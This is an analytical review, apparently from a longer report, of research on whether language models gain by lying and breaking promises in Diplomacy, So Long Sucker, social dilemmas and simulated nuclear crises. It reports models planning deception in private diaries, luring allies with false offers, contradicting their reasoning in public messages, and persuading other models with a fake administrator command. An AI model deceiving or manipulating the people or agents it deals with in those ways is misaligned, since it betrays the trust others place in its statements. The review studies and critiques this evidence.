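In some games, the agents could first negotiate an enforceable contract. In one version, a judge model turned their agreement into a list that a program carried out. In another, the judge reread the whole conversation each turn and decided whether the conversation covered the next step. On the boards where the players needed each other, both reached their goals in 79 percent of games with the list, 61 percent with no contract and 46 percent when the judge reread the conversation.

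An agreement in plain words can apparently give agents a false sense of security even when a judge enforces it correctly. Misinterpretation does not seem to explain the poor result for ordinary language, since the judge was highly accurate and the two kinds of contract covered about the same number of squares. Neither kind covered quite enough, so the players still had to make some further trades. Those with a conversational contract proposed only about half as many as the others, and often explained that their contract made further trades unnecessary.

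Sanctions for broken contracts would also leave most of the lies people tell in Diplomacy unpunished, because only about a third of the lies in Peskov and colleagues' games concerned moves. DeepMind's agents had no way to feign loyalty or invent a threat from a third player, so DeepMind's study can't show whether sanctions would discourage such lies or lead deceivers to tell more of them.

### When memory ends with the game

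DeepMind's agents remembered betrayals only until the end of the game. The Learned Deviator took advantage of this by waiting, on average, until more than four-fifths of the game was over before breaking an agreement, which left its victims little time to respond.

Human players in an online league have even less time to punish a betrayal. Cicero's league games lasted at most eight in-game years, or 40 phases by Tan's count of five a year, which includes phases for retreats and for building new units. The DeepMind games in which the deviator broke a contract lasted over 100 turns on average. In a shorter game, a betrayer faces fewer turns of punishment, so an agent optimized for Cicero's league would probably break more than two or three contracts in a thousand. The league was also anonymous, so players couldn't carry grudges into later games.

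Bachrach and Kramár suggest having the same agents meet over several games, or giving them a system for tracking reputations. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) analyze what such a system needs, using a game in which players take turns deciding whether to help a stranger they will never meet again. If only the two players involved see what happened, self-interested players never help, however long the game goes on. They also never help if they know when the game will end, because cooperation then unravels from the last round backwards.

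Public gossip can change this if the game has no known end. Suppose the helper loses 1 point and the recipient gains 3, and the recipient then tells everyone what the helper did. Players who help only those with a good record can sustain cooperation as long as they value the next round at least a third as much as the present one. When Zhu and colleagues let language-model agents gossip in this way, the agents identified persistent cheats and gradually stopped helping them. The agents could also check the gossip against their own experience, which gave them some protection against false reports.

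Diplomacy players gossip too, but a rumor is useful in the next game only if players keep the same names. It is also harder to check than the gossip in Zhu and colleagues' game, which is about whether someone helped. Diplomacy gossip is often about private promises, and a player who has just lost a supply center has an obvious motive to exaggerate.

Tewolde and colleagues compared several such remedies, using modern language models that always defected in one-off dilemmas. The models cooperated more when they played repeatedly with the same partner, but this effect weakened drastically when their partners varied. Contracts that transferred payments between players worked better, as did neutral mediators that could make decisions on the players' behalf. Diplomacy has neither, since its rules make every agreement unenforceable. In an anonymous game, only the victims' willingness to retaliate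 can deter betrayal, and victims can't retaliate after the final turn.

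## Whether deceptive language models beat honest ones at Diplomacy

Unlike DeepMind's agents, general-purpose language models write their own messages as well as their own orders, so they can flatter, threaten and invent stories. In June 2025 Alex Duffy of Every, a media and software company, published the results of a Diplomacy tournament between such models. According to the article's subtitle, the best of them "learned to lie, deceive, and betray their fellow players". That claim is based on a small number of games, and a larger, later study by Duffy and others gives it little support.

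### The Every tournament

Every's *AI Diplomacy* lists 18 models, seven of which played in each game. Before each set of orders, a model could send up to five messages, to one player or to everyone. The dev.ua news report *Will Gemini try to outsmart his opponents* reports about 15 games in the tournament, while Every's newsletter *Would Your LLM Ever Lie to You?* mentions "dozens". Fifteen games have 105 seats, or about six per model if the organizers divided them evenly.

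OpenAI's o3 was the most successful model, and Duffy credits this largely to deception. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only other model to win. In one game, Gemini was close to victory when o3 secretly organized a coalition against it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 had been Gemini's loyal ally, but o3 won it over by promising a four-way draw, which the tournament's rules did not allow. o3 then eliminated Opus and won.

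The models also kept private diaries. In one entry, o3 wrote that Germany, played by Gemini, "was deliberately misled" and that o3 was preparing to exploit Germany's collapse. This entry is better evidence of premeditated deception than the Cicero transcripts, because Cicero's critics had to infer its plans from its messages and orders.

| Claim | Games behind it |
|---|---|
| o3 did best, and only o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro won | About 15, with no published count of wins per model |
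| o3 lured Claude Opus 4 with a false offer of a draw | One |
| o3 told different players different stories for more than 40 game years | One |
| o3 schemed against its opponents | Several, according to Duffy, who quotes one diary entry |
| Claude Opus 4 refused to betray anyone, even when losing | Not stated |

The last claim comes from the makers' launch note on Product Hunt's *AI Diplomacy* page. It fits poorly with the story of the coalition, because Opus abandoned its ally Gemini to join Gemini's enemies, though it may not have broken an explicit promise.

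The Claude models' losses are also weak evidence against honesty. Every's newsletter describes them as preferring peace even when it meant certain defeat. A player that won't attack will rarely reach 18 centers, whether or not it lies, and an honest player can still attack if it hasn't promised not to. In the coalition game, Opus seems to have lost because it believed an offer that the rules made impossible, a mistake that a deceptive player could also make.

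The other models' results don't clearly support the headline either. According to dev.ua, Gemini won because of its moves, though having Opus as an ally presumably helped. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick planned effective betrayals but never won a game.

### Twenty games as France

To compare models under equal conditions, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2026), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, had each one play France in 20 games. Six copies of Devstral-Small, a small model from the French company Mistral, played the other countries. A program described the board in words and listed every legal order. The players negotiated for three rounds before each set of orders, and the games ended in 1925 if nobody had won by then. Each game produced a score:

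Score = Y_alive + SC + 1_winner × (Y_max − Y_win)

Y_alive is the year the model was eliminated, or the final year if it survived, and SC is the number of supply centers it held at that point. The last term gives a winner extra points for winning early. The published scores make sense if the years count from 1900. A model that survives to 1925 with 12 centers gets 25 + 12 = 37, and one that wins in 1920 with 18 centers gets 25 + 18 + 5 = 48.

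An earlier version of the paper (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) lists the average scores. o3 came first with 41.2, followed by Kimi-K2 with 40.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with 39.5. The lowest of the 12 models listed scored 29.4. The margins of error for the top three are around three points, so their order could easily be due to chance.

### How the researchers counted broken promises

The team tracked promises for four models, in eight games each. One copy of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, picked out promises in France's messages and sorted them into four types: defense (non-aggression pacts), neutrality (commitments not to interfere), offense (joint attacks) and support (help for another player's unit). If GPT-4o found several possible promises, it kept the one it was most confident about. A second copy then compared that promise with France's next orders. It counted the promise as broken if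 France violated it directly or indirectly, or failed to act on it.

To check the method, the researchers had GPT-4o judge 50 messages at three different settings for randomness. The three judges agreed 84 percent of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.5. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0.5 with 84 percent agreement implies 68 percent agreement by chance, which means GPT-4o was only moderately consistent with itself. Duffy and colleagues report no comparison with human experts, so GPT-4o could have misread the same kinds of message every time, and this check would not have detected it.

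| Model | Average score | Defense promises broken | Neutrality | Offense | Support | All promises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2 | 40.6 | 49.3% | 29.9% | 61.6% | 71.8% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39.5 | 18.9% | 10.4% | 59.8% | 65.8% | 35.2% |
| Qwen3 | 35.4 or 31.6 | 34.1% | 25.3% | 62.3% | 74.4% | About 44% |
| Mistral-Small | 31.1 | 28.7% | 23.2% | 78.1% | 76.0% | About 46% |

The overall figures for Qwen3 and Mistral-Small are estimates that weight each type of promise by how often the model made it. Qwen3 has two scores because the team tested two sizes, and it is unclear which size the promise data cover.

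These rates can't be compared with Cicero's, which is a share of all messages. In O'Neill and colleagues' conquest game, human players broke about 35 percent of their agreements, roughly the same share as Gemini 2.5 Flash.

### Broken promises that may have been mistakes

All four models broke most of their offense and support promises and kept most of their promises of peace. Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models understood how much each promise would limit them strategically and broke the most limiting ones. A simpler explanation is that promises of support and joint attacks are harder to carry out, because the model has to write a particular valid order for the right unit, while keeping a promise of peace only requires not attacking the other player.

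The models made many mistakes with their orders. The game engine rejected between 6 and 14 percent of them, and the researchers found that support orders were often invalid. With plain instructions, Mistral-Small also ordered nearly 59 percent of its units to hold, which would break any promise that those units would attack. This probably helps explain why the model broke 78 percent of its offense promises, so that rate is weak evidence that it meant to deceive anyone.

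A broken promise of peace is a better sign of betrayal, because a model rarely invades an ally by omission. Kimi-K2 broke about 36 percent of its defense and neutrality promises combined, compared with 27 percent for Qwen3, 26 percent for Mistral-Small and 13 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Kimi-K2 broke its promises of peace almost three times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash but scored only about one point more, well within the margin of error. Mistral-Small broke them about as often as Qwen3 and came last. Across the four models, the correlation between score and the overall share of promises broken is close to zero.

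Four models are too few to establish that honesty makes no difference. They also differ in tactical skill, which could hide an effect in either direction. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Kimi-K2 could have scored equally because Gemini chose better moves and Kimi-K2 made up for it by betraying its neighbors, in which case deception was valuable. Kimi-K2 could also have had better tactics but lost that advantage because its neighbors stopped trusting it.

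The models may also have differed in how much they stood to gain by breaking their promises. They broke more promises to their immediate neighbors, whom they could most easily attack. A player gives up almost nothing by keeping a promise not to interfere with a distant power, and neutrality promises made up 42 percent of Gemini 2.5 Flash's promises but only 30 percent of Kimi-K2's.

The tracker cannot settle the question about the tournament, because neither o3 nor Claude Opus 4 was among the four models. It also compared each promise only with the next set of orders. To establish the "sophisticated betrayal timing" they write of, Duffy and colleagues would have to show that a model kept its promises for several turns and then chose a good moment to stop. The diaries would help separate lies from mistakes. A model has lied if it writes in its diary that it will attack Germany and then promises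 Germany peace, but not if it plans to support Germany and gets the order wrong.

### What weak opponents do to the comparison

Devstral-Small is a poor stand-in for an experienced Diplomacy player. Small models may be unusually easy to fool, which would make lying look more effective than it is. They may also be so easy to beat that a strong model wins territory whether it lies or not, which would hide any benefit from lying.

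How well deception works also depends heavily on whether opponents punish betrayal, as it did in DeepMind's experiments. Duffy and colleagues don't report how Devstral-Small responded to broken promises. They do report that Kimi-K2 wrote aggressive messages when it played weak opponents but became more restrained against strong ones, so its record against Devstral-Small may not predict how it would treat a player able to retaliate.

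The same problem affects other contests between models. In *So Long Sucker*, a four-player game from 1950, a player has to betray an ally to win. A commenter on a post about a 2026 experiment with the game, also titled *So Long Sucker*, objected that Gemini's opponents on the leaderboard were three small open models. The commenter argued that it wasn't much of a contest, since the win rates were 90, 10, 0 and 0 percent.

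### Lies, apologies and fake commands

Duffy and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they told a model to lie. They set up a position in the spring of 1920 in which all six other powers regarded Turkey as an enemy. The model playing Turkey had one round of negotiations to improve its standing. The researchers assigned it one of six methods: reasoning with the others, apologizing sincerely, lying, appealing to their empathy, appealing to their sense of fairness, or sending a fake administrator's command that told the recipient to obey.

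DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played Turkey 20 times with each method, and Mistral-Small played all the other powers. An attempt counted as a success if another power stopped classifying Turkey as an enemy.

Lies worked 11 percent of the time. Lies and sincere apologies both did markedly better than appeals to reason, empathy or fairness, which almost never worked. The fake command worked 31 percent of the time and changed attitudes much more. Nobody had told Mistral-Small either to obey or to resist such commands.

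This experiment isolates the effect of lying better than the promise tracker does, because the same models played the same position with different instructions. It shows that a lie can be more persuasive than an argument, at least to Mistral-Small. But apologizing also worked, so the experiment doesn't show that a liar does better than an honest player who chooses the right words. The researchers don't report whether the apologies were honest, and a model told to sound sorry might well have promised good behavior it didn't plan to deliver.

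Success here also meant only that another power changed its label for Turkey. The test ended before anyone could act on the new label or discover the lie. Replaying a single moment takes about one-eightieth as much computation as playing full games, but it leaves out the later loss of trust that the argument for honesty depends on.

### o3 without negotiation

Duffy and colleagues compared o3 with Kimi-K2 in Diplomacy games with and without negotiation. With negotiation, o3 scored 0.65 points more than Kimi-K2, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.79). Its lead grew to 3.1 points without negotiation (p = 0.021). These results suggest that o3 doesn't owe its success to deception, since it should then have lost much of its advantage when nobody could talk.

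Their explanation is that o3 was on good terms with its neighbors and became reluctant to take territory from them. The tournament reports describe nearly the opposite behavior, with o3 befriending its neighbors in order to destroy them. Both accounts could be true, since o3 faced much stronger models in the tournament. But the comparison doesn't support the idea that o3's strength came from talking.

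The experiment gives only weak support to the idea that negotiation hurt o3's performance. The reported p-values imply standard errors of about 2.4 points with negotiation and 1.3 without. The lead changed by 2.45 points, with a standard error of about 2.7, so the true effect of negotiation could well have been zero. Even if there was an effect, negotiation may have helped Kimi-K2 rather than hurt o3. Kimi-K2 broke half its promises, so deception might have contributed to such a gain, but the experiment can't separate the effect of deception from that of sincere cooperation.

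### Instructions to attack

A change in instructions unrelated to honesty affected results far more. Most models wasted turns by holding their units in place, so the researchers rewrote the instructions to demand attacks, including a line telling the model that its units were "conquistadors, not castle guards". Devstral-Small, playing France, then won nine games out of ten, up from three, and captured nearly twice as many supply centers.

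Every's *To Improve LLMs, Coach Them Like Athletes in an Arena*, an August 2025 follow-up, describes a similar change in OpenAI's GPT-5, which was a pushover until Duffy's team told it to be aggressive. In the same tests, Claude Sonnet 4 did better than any other model on plain instructions, although o3 led overall. Every had earlier described the Claude models as unable to abandon their cooperative instincts even when survival required deception. If that was true of Sonnet 4, it didn't hurt the model's results much against weak opponents.

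These results suggest that the models that lost the 2025 tournament may instead have lost because they attacked too little. A stab in Diplomacy usually involves both deception and aggression, so counting only wins and broken promises will make the effect of aggression look like an effect of deception.

### What successful human negotiators write

Li, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, looked for the tactics that are associated with success among human players. They had a language model label each message in about 4,000 webDiplomacy games for eight tactics: discussing moves, sharing information about other players, reasoning, building rapport, apologizing, offering personal thoughts, paying compliments and giving reassurance.

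All eight tactics correlated with gaining more supply centers in the same year. The correlation was strongest for discussing moves, at 0.24, which accounts for about 6 percent of the variation in gains. Rapport was second, at 0.20. Winners also used these tactics more than losers with the same number of centers did.

The direction of causation is uncertain. Players who wrote more used more of every tactic. Players who are doing well and have allies to coordinate with have more reason to write, while those about to be eliminated may stop writing.

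Lying isn't one of the eight tactics, and the labels don't distinguish true messages from false ones. If England promises to support Germany, the message counts as discussing a move whether England means it or is about to attack. Reassurance also gets the same label when it precedes a betrayal. The correlations therefore can't show whether the successful players' warm messages were honest.

In the second half of the study, Li and colleagues trained three small language models to negotiate more like people. Before training, the models offered less reassurance and fewer personal thoughts than people did. The training data consisted of 18,420 turns of dialogue from phases in which the human player went on to gain centers. Training brought the models' tactics closer to people's, but selecting dialogue this way will also keep lies that worked. Li and colleagues describe no precaution like the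 labels that Meta's team used when training Cicero. They also did not test whether the trained models won more games.

### Richelieu against Cicero

Guan, Kong and colleagues (2024) came closer to a direct contest between an agent that may lie and one whose messages follow its plans. They built Richelieu, an agent based on a general-purpose language model, and had it play Cicero. Before it writes a message, Richelieu answers questions about whether the other player is lying, what that player really intends, whether they are an enemy, and whether it needs to deceive them. It also keeps a credibility score for each player, based on whether their earlier statements matched their actions.

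Richelieu won slightly more often than Cicero. In games with four copies of Richelieu and three of Cicero, each Richelieu won 6.83 percent of games on average and each Cicero 6.03 percent. With three copies of Richelieu and four of Cicero, they won 6.70 and 6.10 percent. Most games ended without an outright winner.

Guan and colleagues typically ran 1,000 games per comparison. At that sample size, each of these differences has a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points, and even together they could be due to chance. Richelieu had a clearer lead in drawn games, where it more often held the most centers.

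The two agents differ in nearly every other way too. Richelieu sets medium-term goals, remembers earlier games and learns by playing against copies of itself. Guan and colleagues added these parts one at a time to see which mattered, in games with three copies of Richelieu and four of Cicero.

| Version of Richelieu | Wins | Defeats |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 0.4% | 94.6% |
| With a model of other players | 0.7% | 87.5% |
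| With goals as well | 3.3% | 65.3% |
| With the negotiation questions as well | 3.8% | 57.3% |
| With memory and reflection as well | 5.2% | 48.7% |
| With self-play as well | 6.7% | 44.4% |

The negotiation questions raised the win rate by only half a percentage point but cut the defeat rate by eight points, so they seem to have helped Richelieu survive more than win. Most of the questions are about detecting other players' lies and intentions, and only one is about telling lies, so much of the benefit may have come from being harder to exploit. Guan and colleagues don't report results for a version without the question about whether to deceive, which would have separated the benefit of deceiving from the benefit of detecting deception.

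### Newer models and honesty by instruction

The models in the 2025 tournament are now several generations old, and their reputations may not carry over to their successors or to other games. *Four Bridges* (2026) tested much newer models in a game where only one agent knows that a certain room is deadly. Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6 deceived the other agents in every run, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra did so in only 6 percent. Outcomes still varied little. At least one uninformed agent entered the room in 94 percent of runs, and only full disclosure of the danger changed that rate.

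In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of opposing states in a nuclear crisis, and found that they signaled intentions they did not mean to follow. Talk can also be useless to both honest and dishonest players. In *Age of LLM* (2026), 15 models played 54 one-on-one strategy matches and sent many diplomatic proposals, but a player accepted peace only once. These matches had no third party for the two players to cooperate against.

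A researcher could test the value of honesty directly by giving two copies of one model different instructions about lying, but would have to check that the "honest" copy behaves differently from the other. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) used a game about managing a shared environment, in which agents announced what they would do next turn and only some had permission to lie. The announcements were false 65 percent of the time with permission and 44 percent without it. Most false announcements were threats that the agent didn't carry out or attacks on a different target from the one it had named. Promises of peace followed by an attack made up at most about 2 percent of announcements, with or without permission.

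Softmax's *Cogplomacy*, a running Diplomacy league, already has most of what such a test needs. Competitors write instructions for players that all run on Claude, so differences in results come from the instructions, not the underlying model. Players can attach pledges to their messages, promising to keep peace, give support or stay out of a province. A program checks each pledge against the orders and records a broken one as a stab. The league has completed 475 rounds, but its public ranking shows only ratings, not each player's stabs.

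Someone could test this by entering two players with identical instructions, except that one must never break a pledge or make a promise it doesn't plan to keep. The program would detect broken pledges automatically, but not lies in ordinary message text. The test also wouldn't measure the value of a lasting reputation, because players in this league know each other only by country.

Determining whether deceptive language models beat honest ones at Diplomacy would take many more games than anyone has so far devoted to one comparison of language models. In Duffy and colleagues' tests, with 20 games per model, the difference between o3 and Kimi-K2 had a standard error of about 2.4 points. With similar variation, detecting a two-point benefit from lying would take roughly 230 games each for the honest and deceptive versions of a model. The 20 games with o3 cost $250, so 230 would cost about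 $2,900 per version.

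## What language models gain by breaking promises in simpler games

It is hard to tell how much a single broken promise helped or hurt a player in Diplomacy, because so much else happens before the game ends. In a small game with fixed payoffs, researchers can compare what a player earned by breaking its word with what it would have earned by keeping it. Several 2026 studies use such games to test language models.

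### Promises that researchers wrote for the models

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in six one-round games with three to five players. Each model read the rules, the move it had supposedly announced, and the other players' announcements, then chose its real move. The researchers wrote all the announcements so that every model faced the same situations.

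For each situation, they calculated the most that player *i* could gain by breaking its promise if everyone else kept theirs:

Γᵢ = maxₐ uᵢ(*a*, p₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(pᵢ, p₋ᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the move the player announced, p₋ᵢ stands for the moves the others announced, and uᵢ is the player's payoff.

In one game, three players each catch up to five fish from a lake. If they catch more than nine in total, the lake collapses and nobody gets anything. Suppose one player announces a catch of two and the others announce four each. If all three keep their word, they catch ten and get nothing. If the first player catches one fish instead, it earns 1 and the others earn 4 each. Γ is therefore 1, and the broken promise helps everyone.

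The models broke 56.6 percent of their promises on average, but many breaches were harmless or even useful, as in the fishing example. The researchers therefore sorted the breaches by who would benefit if the other players kept their promises.

| Effect of the broken promise | How often models broke a promise this way when they could |
|---|---|
| Helps the breaker without harming the group | 72.9% |
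| Helps the breaker and harms the group | 38.4% |
| Helps the group but not the breaker | 27.7% |
| Helps neither | 19.3% |

Models were about half as likely to take a gain when it came at the group's expense. Some of the breaches that helped nobody may have been failed gambles. For example, a player might offer to do a task that would lower its own payoff, then back out in the hope that another player would do it.

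Models varied widely around these averages. In the Diner's Dilemma, a group agrees to split a restaurant bill equally. An expensive dish is worth 10 to the person who eats it and costs 8, while a cheap one is worth 5 and costs 2. With five diners, a player who switches from cheap to expensive gets 5 more in enjoyment and pays 6/5 = 1.2 more, for a net gain of 3.8. The other four also pay 1.2 more each, or 4.8 in total. In this five-player game, six of the nine models broke every promise to order the cheap dish. Llama 3.3 broke only one in five of those promises, but it also broke every promise to order the *expensive* dish, so it apparently preferred the cheap dish whatever it had announced.

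These results are weak evidence about deception. The models had not chosen their promises, they were instructed to maximize their payoff, and there was no later round in which anyone could respond. The study measures how much weight a model gives to a promise attributed to it, not whether it would make a false promise itself.

Shi and colleagues also had GPT-5.1 grade the models' explanations for 20,428 broken promises. In about half of them, the model did not mention its announcement. In about 16 percent, it openly described breaking its word or reasoned about the announcement strategically. The researchers conclude that most breaches came from models pursuing a payoff without reflecting on the promise. That may be right, but the prompt asked only for brief reasoning, so a model could have noticed the conflict without mentioning it. At least one explanation also contradicts the recorded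 action, since Qwen3-30B argued for keeping its promise to catch no fish but was recorded as catching five.

### Promises the models planned to break

In *When Agents Lie*, Shi and colleagues had GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick write their own announcements. Groups of five agents played the same six games for ten rounds. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement, read the others' announcements and then chose its move. After each round, the agents saw everyone's moves and payoffs and rated each other's trustworthiness from 1 to 5. They could consult these ratings in the next round.

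The private plans help distinguish premeditated deception from a change of mind. The researchers counted a breach as premeditated if the agent's plan already differed from what it later announced. Where models broke their word most often, more than 90 percent of breaches were premeditated.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in a game where at least one player has to volunteer to take a small loss to spare the group a large one. It broke 29 percent of its announcements, but only 4.5 percent of those breaches were premeditated. When it broke an announcement, it had usually made it sincerely and then changed its move after hearing the others. That resembles Meta's account of Cicero, and it shows that the same model can plan its lies in one game and be merely unreliable in another.

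The plans are an imperfect record of the agents' intent. The planning prompt had separate questions about what each agent would do and what it would say, which may have suggested to the agents that the two could differ.

### Equal dishonesty, unequal payoffs

The Diner's Dilemma shows that the rate of broken promises is a poor guide to who profits. With five diners, each player earns the value of its own dish minus a fifth of the bill.

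| Orders of the other four | Payoff from ordering cheap | Payoff from ordering expensive |
|---|---|---|
| All cheap | 3.0 | 6.8 |
| All expensive | −1.8 | 2.0 |

For instance, a player who orders the expensive dish while the other four order the cheap one earns 10 − (8 + 4 × 2)/5 = 6.8. Each player does better by ordering the expensive dish, whatever the others order, but all five do better if they all order the cheap dish than if they all order the expensive one.

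| Model in all five seats | Announcements broken | Usual order | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 98.4% | Cheap | 2.99 |
| GPT-5.2 | 96.7% | Expensive | 2.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 26.7% | Expensive | 2.00 |

GPT-5.2 and Llama broke their promises about equally often, but in opposite directions. The GPT-5.2 agents announced cheap dishes and ordered expensive ones. If one agent had done this while the other four kept their promises, it would have earned 6.8. Since all five did it, each earned 2.00. The agents' average trust rating for each other was only 1.17, so the false promises probably fooled hardly anyone.

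The Llama agents announced expensive dishes and ordered cheap ones. They earned almost exactly what they would have earned by promising to order cheap dishes and doing so, so it isn't clear why they made the false announcements.

In the first round, Claude never ordered what it had announced. After that it mostly admitted that it would order the expensive dish, but its payoff stayed at 2.00 because its orders didn't change.

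Differences appeared when the models played together. A single Llama agent that announced first among four GPT-5.2 agents earned 0.82 per round, while they earned 2.37 each. Among four Claude agents, it earned 0.02, while they earned 2.62 each. If the other four agents always ordered the expensive dish, Llama must have ordered the cheap one in about 31 percent of rounds with GPT-5.2 (2 − 3.8 × 0.31 = 0.82) and 52 percent with Claude.

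Shi and colleagues attribute this to a misunderstanding, in which Llama treats announcements as commitments and the other models do not. The evidence for this is weak. Llama's orders matched the GPT-5.2 agents' announcements only 52 percent of the time, and when it played with copies of itself, it ordered cheap dishes even though the other copies had announced expensive ones. Llama may have tended to cooperate with or without a promise.

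An agent could also take advantage of Llama without lying much. A single Claude agent that announced last among four Llama agents earned 5.54 per round, against about 1.98 for each of them, while breaking only 15 percent of its announcements. Since a cheap dish can earn at most 3.0 and an expensive one at most 6.8, Claude must have ordered the expensive dish in at least two-thirds of rounds. Because it broke so few announcements, it must have truthfully announced that order in at least half of all rounds, so most of its profit came from ordering the expensive dish rather than from lying about it.

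### False threats and diversions

*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* placed twenty copies of GPT-5 mini in a game where they built up industry and armies while drawing on a shared natural resource, and everyone lost if it ran out. Each turn, an agent could attack a neighbor and declare a target for the next turn. Giving the agents permission to lie raised the share of false declarations from 44 to 65 percent.

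Permission raised the share of declarations that were diversions, in which an agent named one target and attacked another, from 17 to 34 percent. The rules of combat give an attacker a reason to do this. The larger army wins, each side loses as many units as the defender had, and the attacker can steal one block of industry for each unit it has left. An attacker with eight units can steal three blocks from a target with five, but only one if an honest warning leads the target to build two more units.

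Some of the false declarations were probably changes of plan, because each agent declared its target a turn in advance and then saw its neighbors' new strength before acting. An agent that dropped a threat because the target had armed itself may have been sincere when it made the threat. The low rate of backstabs (attacks after a promise of peace) is a share of all declarations, so the share of peace promises that were broken could be higher.

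Groups with permission to lie did better on average, with the share of agents that survived rising from 26 to 40 percent, or from 32 to 47 percent when agents could see how truthful their neighbors had been. This doesn't establish that lying benefits the liar, because every agent in a group had the same permission. Testing that would require comparing agents that lied more with agents in the same group that lied less. When agents could see their neighbors' records, they backstabbed less often but made false declarations at about the same overall rate.

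### A game in which every alliance must end

*So Long Sucker* comes closer to Diplomacy, since players need allies but only one can win. They place colored chips on piles and capture piles by matching colors. A player who runs out of chips has to get help from another player or leave the game. *We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game*, the experimenters' own report, covers 162 games between language models. Gemini 3 Flash played against GPT-OSS 120B, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 32B.

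Which model won more often depended on the length of the game. With three chips per player, games lasted about 17 turns, and GPT-OSS won 67 percent of them while Gemini won 9 percent. With seven chips per player, games lasted about 54 turns, and Gemini won 90 percent while GPT-OSS won 10 percent.

The experimenters attribute the reversal to manipulation that builds up over a long game. Gemini would offer to hold an ally's chips, call the arrangement an "alliance bank", and promise to return them once the board was clear. Later it would announce that the bank had closed. A promise to return chips is a lie if the player never plans to return them, although the report describes this tactic as misleading without technically lying. The experimenters also found 107 cases in which a model's private reasoning contradicted its public messages. In one, Gemini planned to eliminate Yellow and then betray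 Blue, but told Yellow that the two of them could both win.

Besides manipulation, skill could also explain Gemini's wins, because a longer game gives more of an advantage to a player that keeps track of the board and plans ahead. The report gives no results for games without talk, so we can't separate the effect of Gemini's deception from that of its skill.

Gemini behaved differently in 16 games against three copies of itself. It never mentioned an alliance bank, and the players referred 377 times to a system of taking turns. The experimenters conclude that Gemini cooperates with equals and exploits weaker players. This is plausible, though the copies may also have cooperated because they tended to propose and accept the same ideas. The experimenters also report that each copy won about a quarter of the games, but because each game has one winner among four copies, their average win rate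 must be 25 percent however much they deceive each other.

### Credibility in a simulated nuclear crisis

Payne used simulated nuclear crises to measure how keeping or breaking its word affected a model's reputation. On each turn, both sides simultaneously chose a public signal and an action, which did not have to match. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored them by severity, with 125 and above for nuclear threats, 450 and above for using tactical weapons, and 1,000 for all-out war. The players saw descriptions of the options but not the scores. They rated each other's credibility throughout the crisis.

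| Model | Actions that matched signals | Ratings of "highly credible" | Ratings of "not credible" | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72–75% | 51% | 8% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72–75% | 52% | 9% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 21% | 21% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

Models that acted as they had signaled did earn credibility. Gemini went against its signals most often, and its opponents trusted it least. But credibility alone didn't win games, since Claude and GPT-5.2 had almost identical reputations and opposite results.

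When the stakes were low, Claude's actions matched its signals 84 percent of the time. At higher levels of escalation, most of its actions were more aggressive than its signals. On turn 40 of one game, the last turn allowed, it signaled nuclear posturing (175) but issued a strategic nuclear threat (850), and its opponent had no turn left to respond. In this, Claude resembled the untrustworthy candidate in Salonen and Wiberg's model, who behaves well until there is little left to lose.

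GPT-5.2 was also credible, but in games without a deadline both its signals and its actions were restrained. Its opponents learned from its honest signals that it was unwilling to fight and that they could escalate safely, while GPT-5.2 gained nothing from this honesty.

In games with a deadline, that same reputation helped GPT-5.2 surprise its opponents. In one game against Gemini, it signaled 350 on turn 18 but took an action of only 80. On turn 19 it signaled a nuclear campaign (725) and chose the same action, which the simulation's random accidents then raised to all-out war. Gemini had predicted a conventional attack, citing GPT-5.2's habit of doing less than it said.

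Payne describes GPT-5.2 as exploiting its reputation, but the model may not have planned this. The reasoning Payne quotes for the strike includes the approaching deadline and the military position, but not the opponent's expectations. The sample is also small, with only 21 games, and in three of them a model played itself. The deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed to the results.

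### When a broken promise pays

The incentive to break a promise depends first on the payoffs. In the Weakest Link game, five players each choose an effort from 0 to 5, and each earns three times the lowest effort in the group minus twice its own. If everyone has promised an effort of 5, a player earns 5 by keeping its promise and 4 by lowering its effort to 4. Claude Opus 4.6 kept every promise in this game and earned the maximum of 5.00 per round. GPT-5.2 broke 15 percent of its promises and earned 0.62 per round, while Llama broke 25 percent and earned 2.44.

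In the Diner's Dilemma, by contrast, a player always gains 3.8 in the current round by switching to the expensive dish. Whether switching raises its total over ten rounds depends on how the others respond. Suppose all five players have been keeping a promise to order the cheap dish, and once one breaks it, the other four will order the expensive dish for the rest of the game. The player who breaks it gains 3.8 immediately but then earns 2.0 instead of 3.0 in every later round, so breaking the promise raises its total only if three or fewer rounds remain after the current one. If the others never respond, breaking the promise raises its total in any round.

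The language models often failed to protect themselves against broken promises. Llama kept losing to GPT-5.2 and Claude for all ten rounds, although it could see what they had ordered. Breaking promises looks more profitable against such opponents than it would be against DeepMind's Sanctioning Agents, which turn on a player that betrays them.

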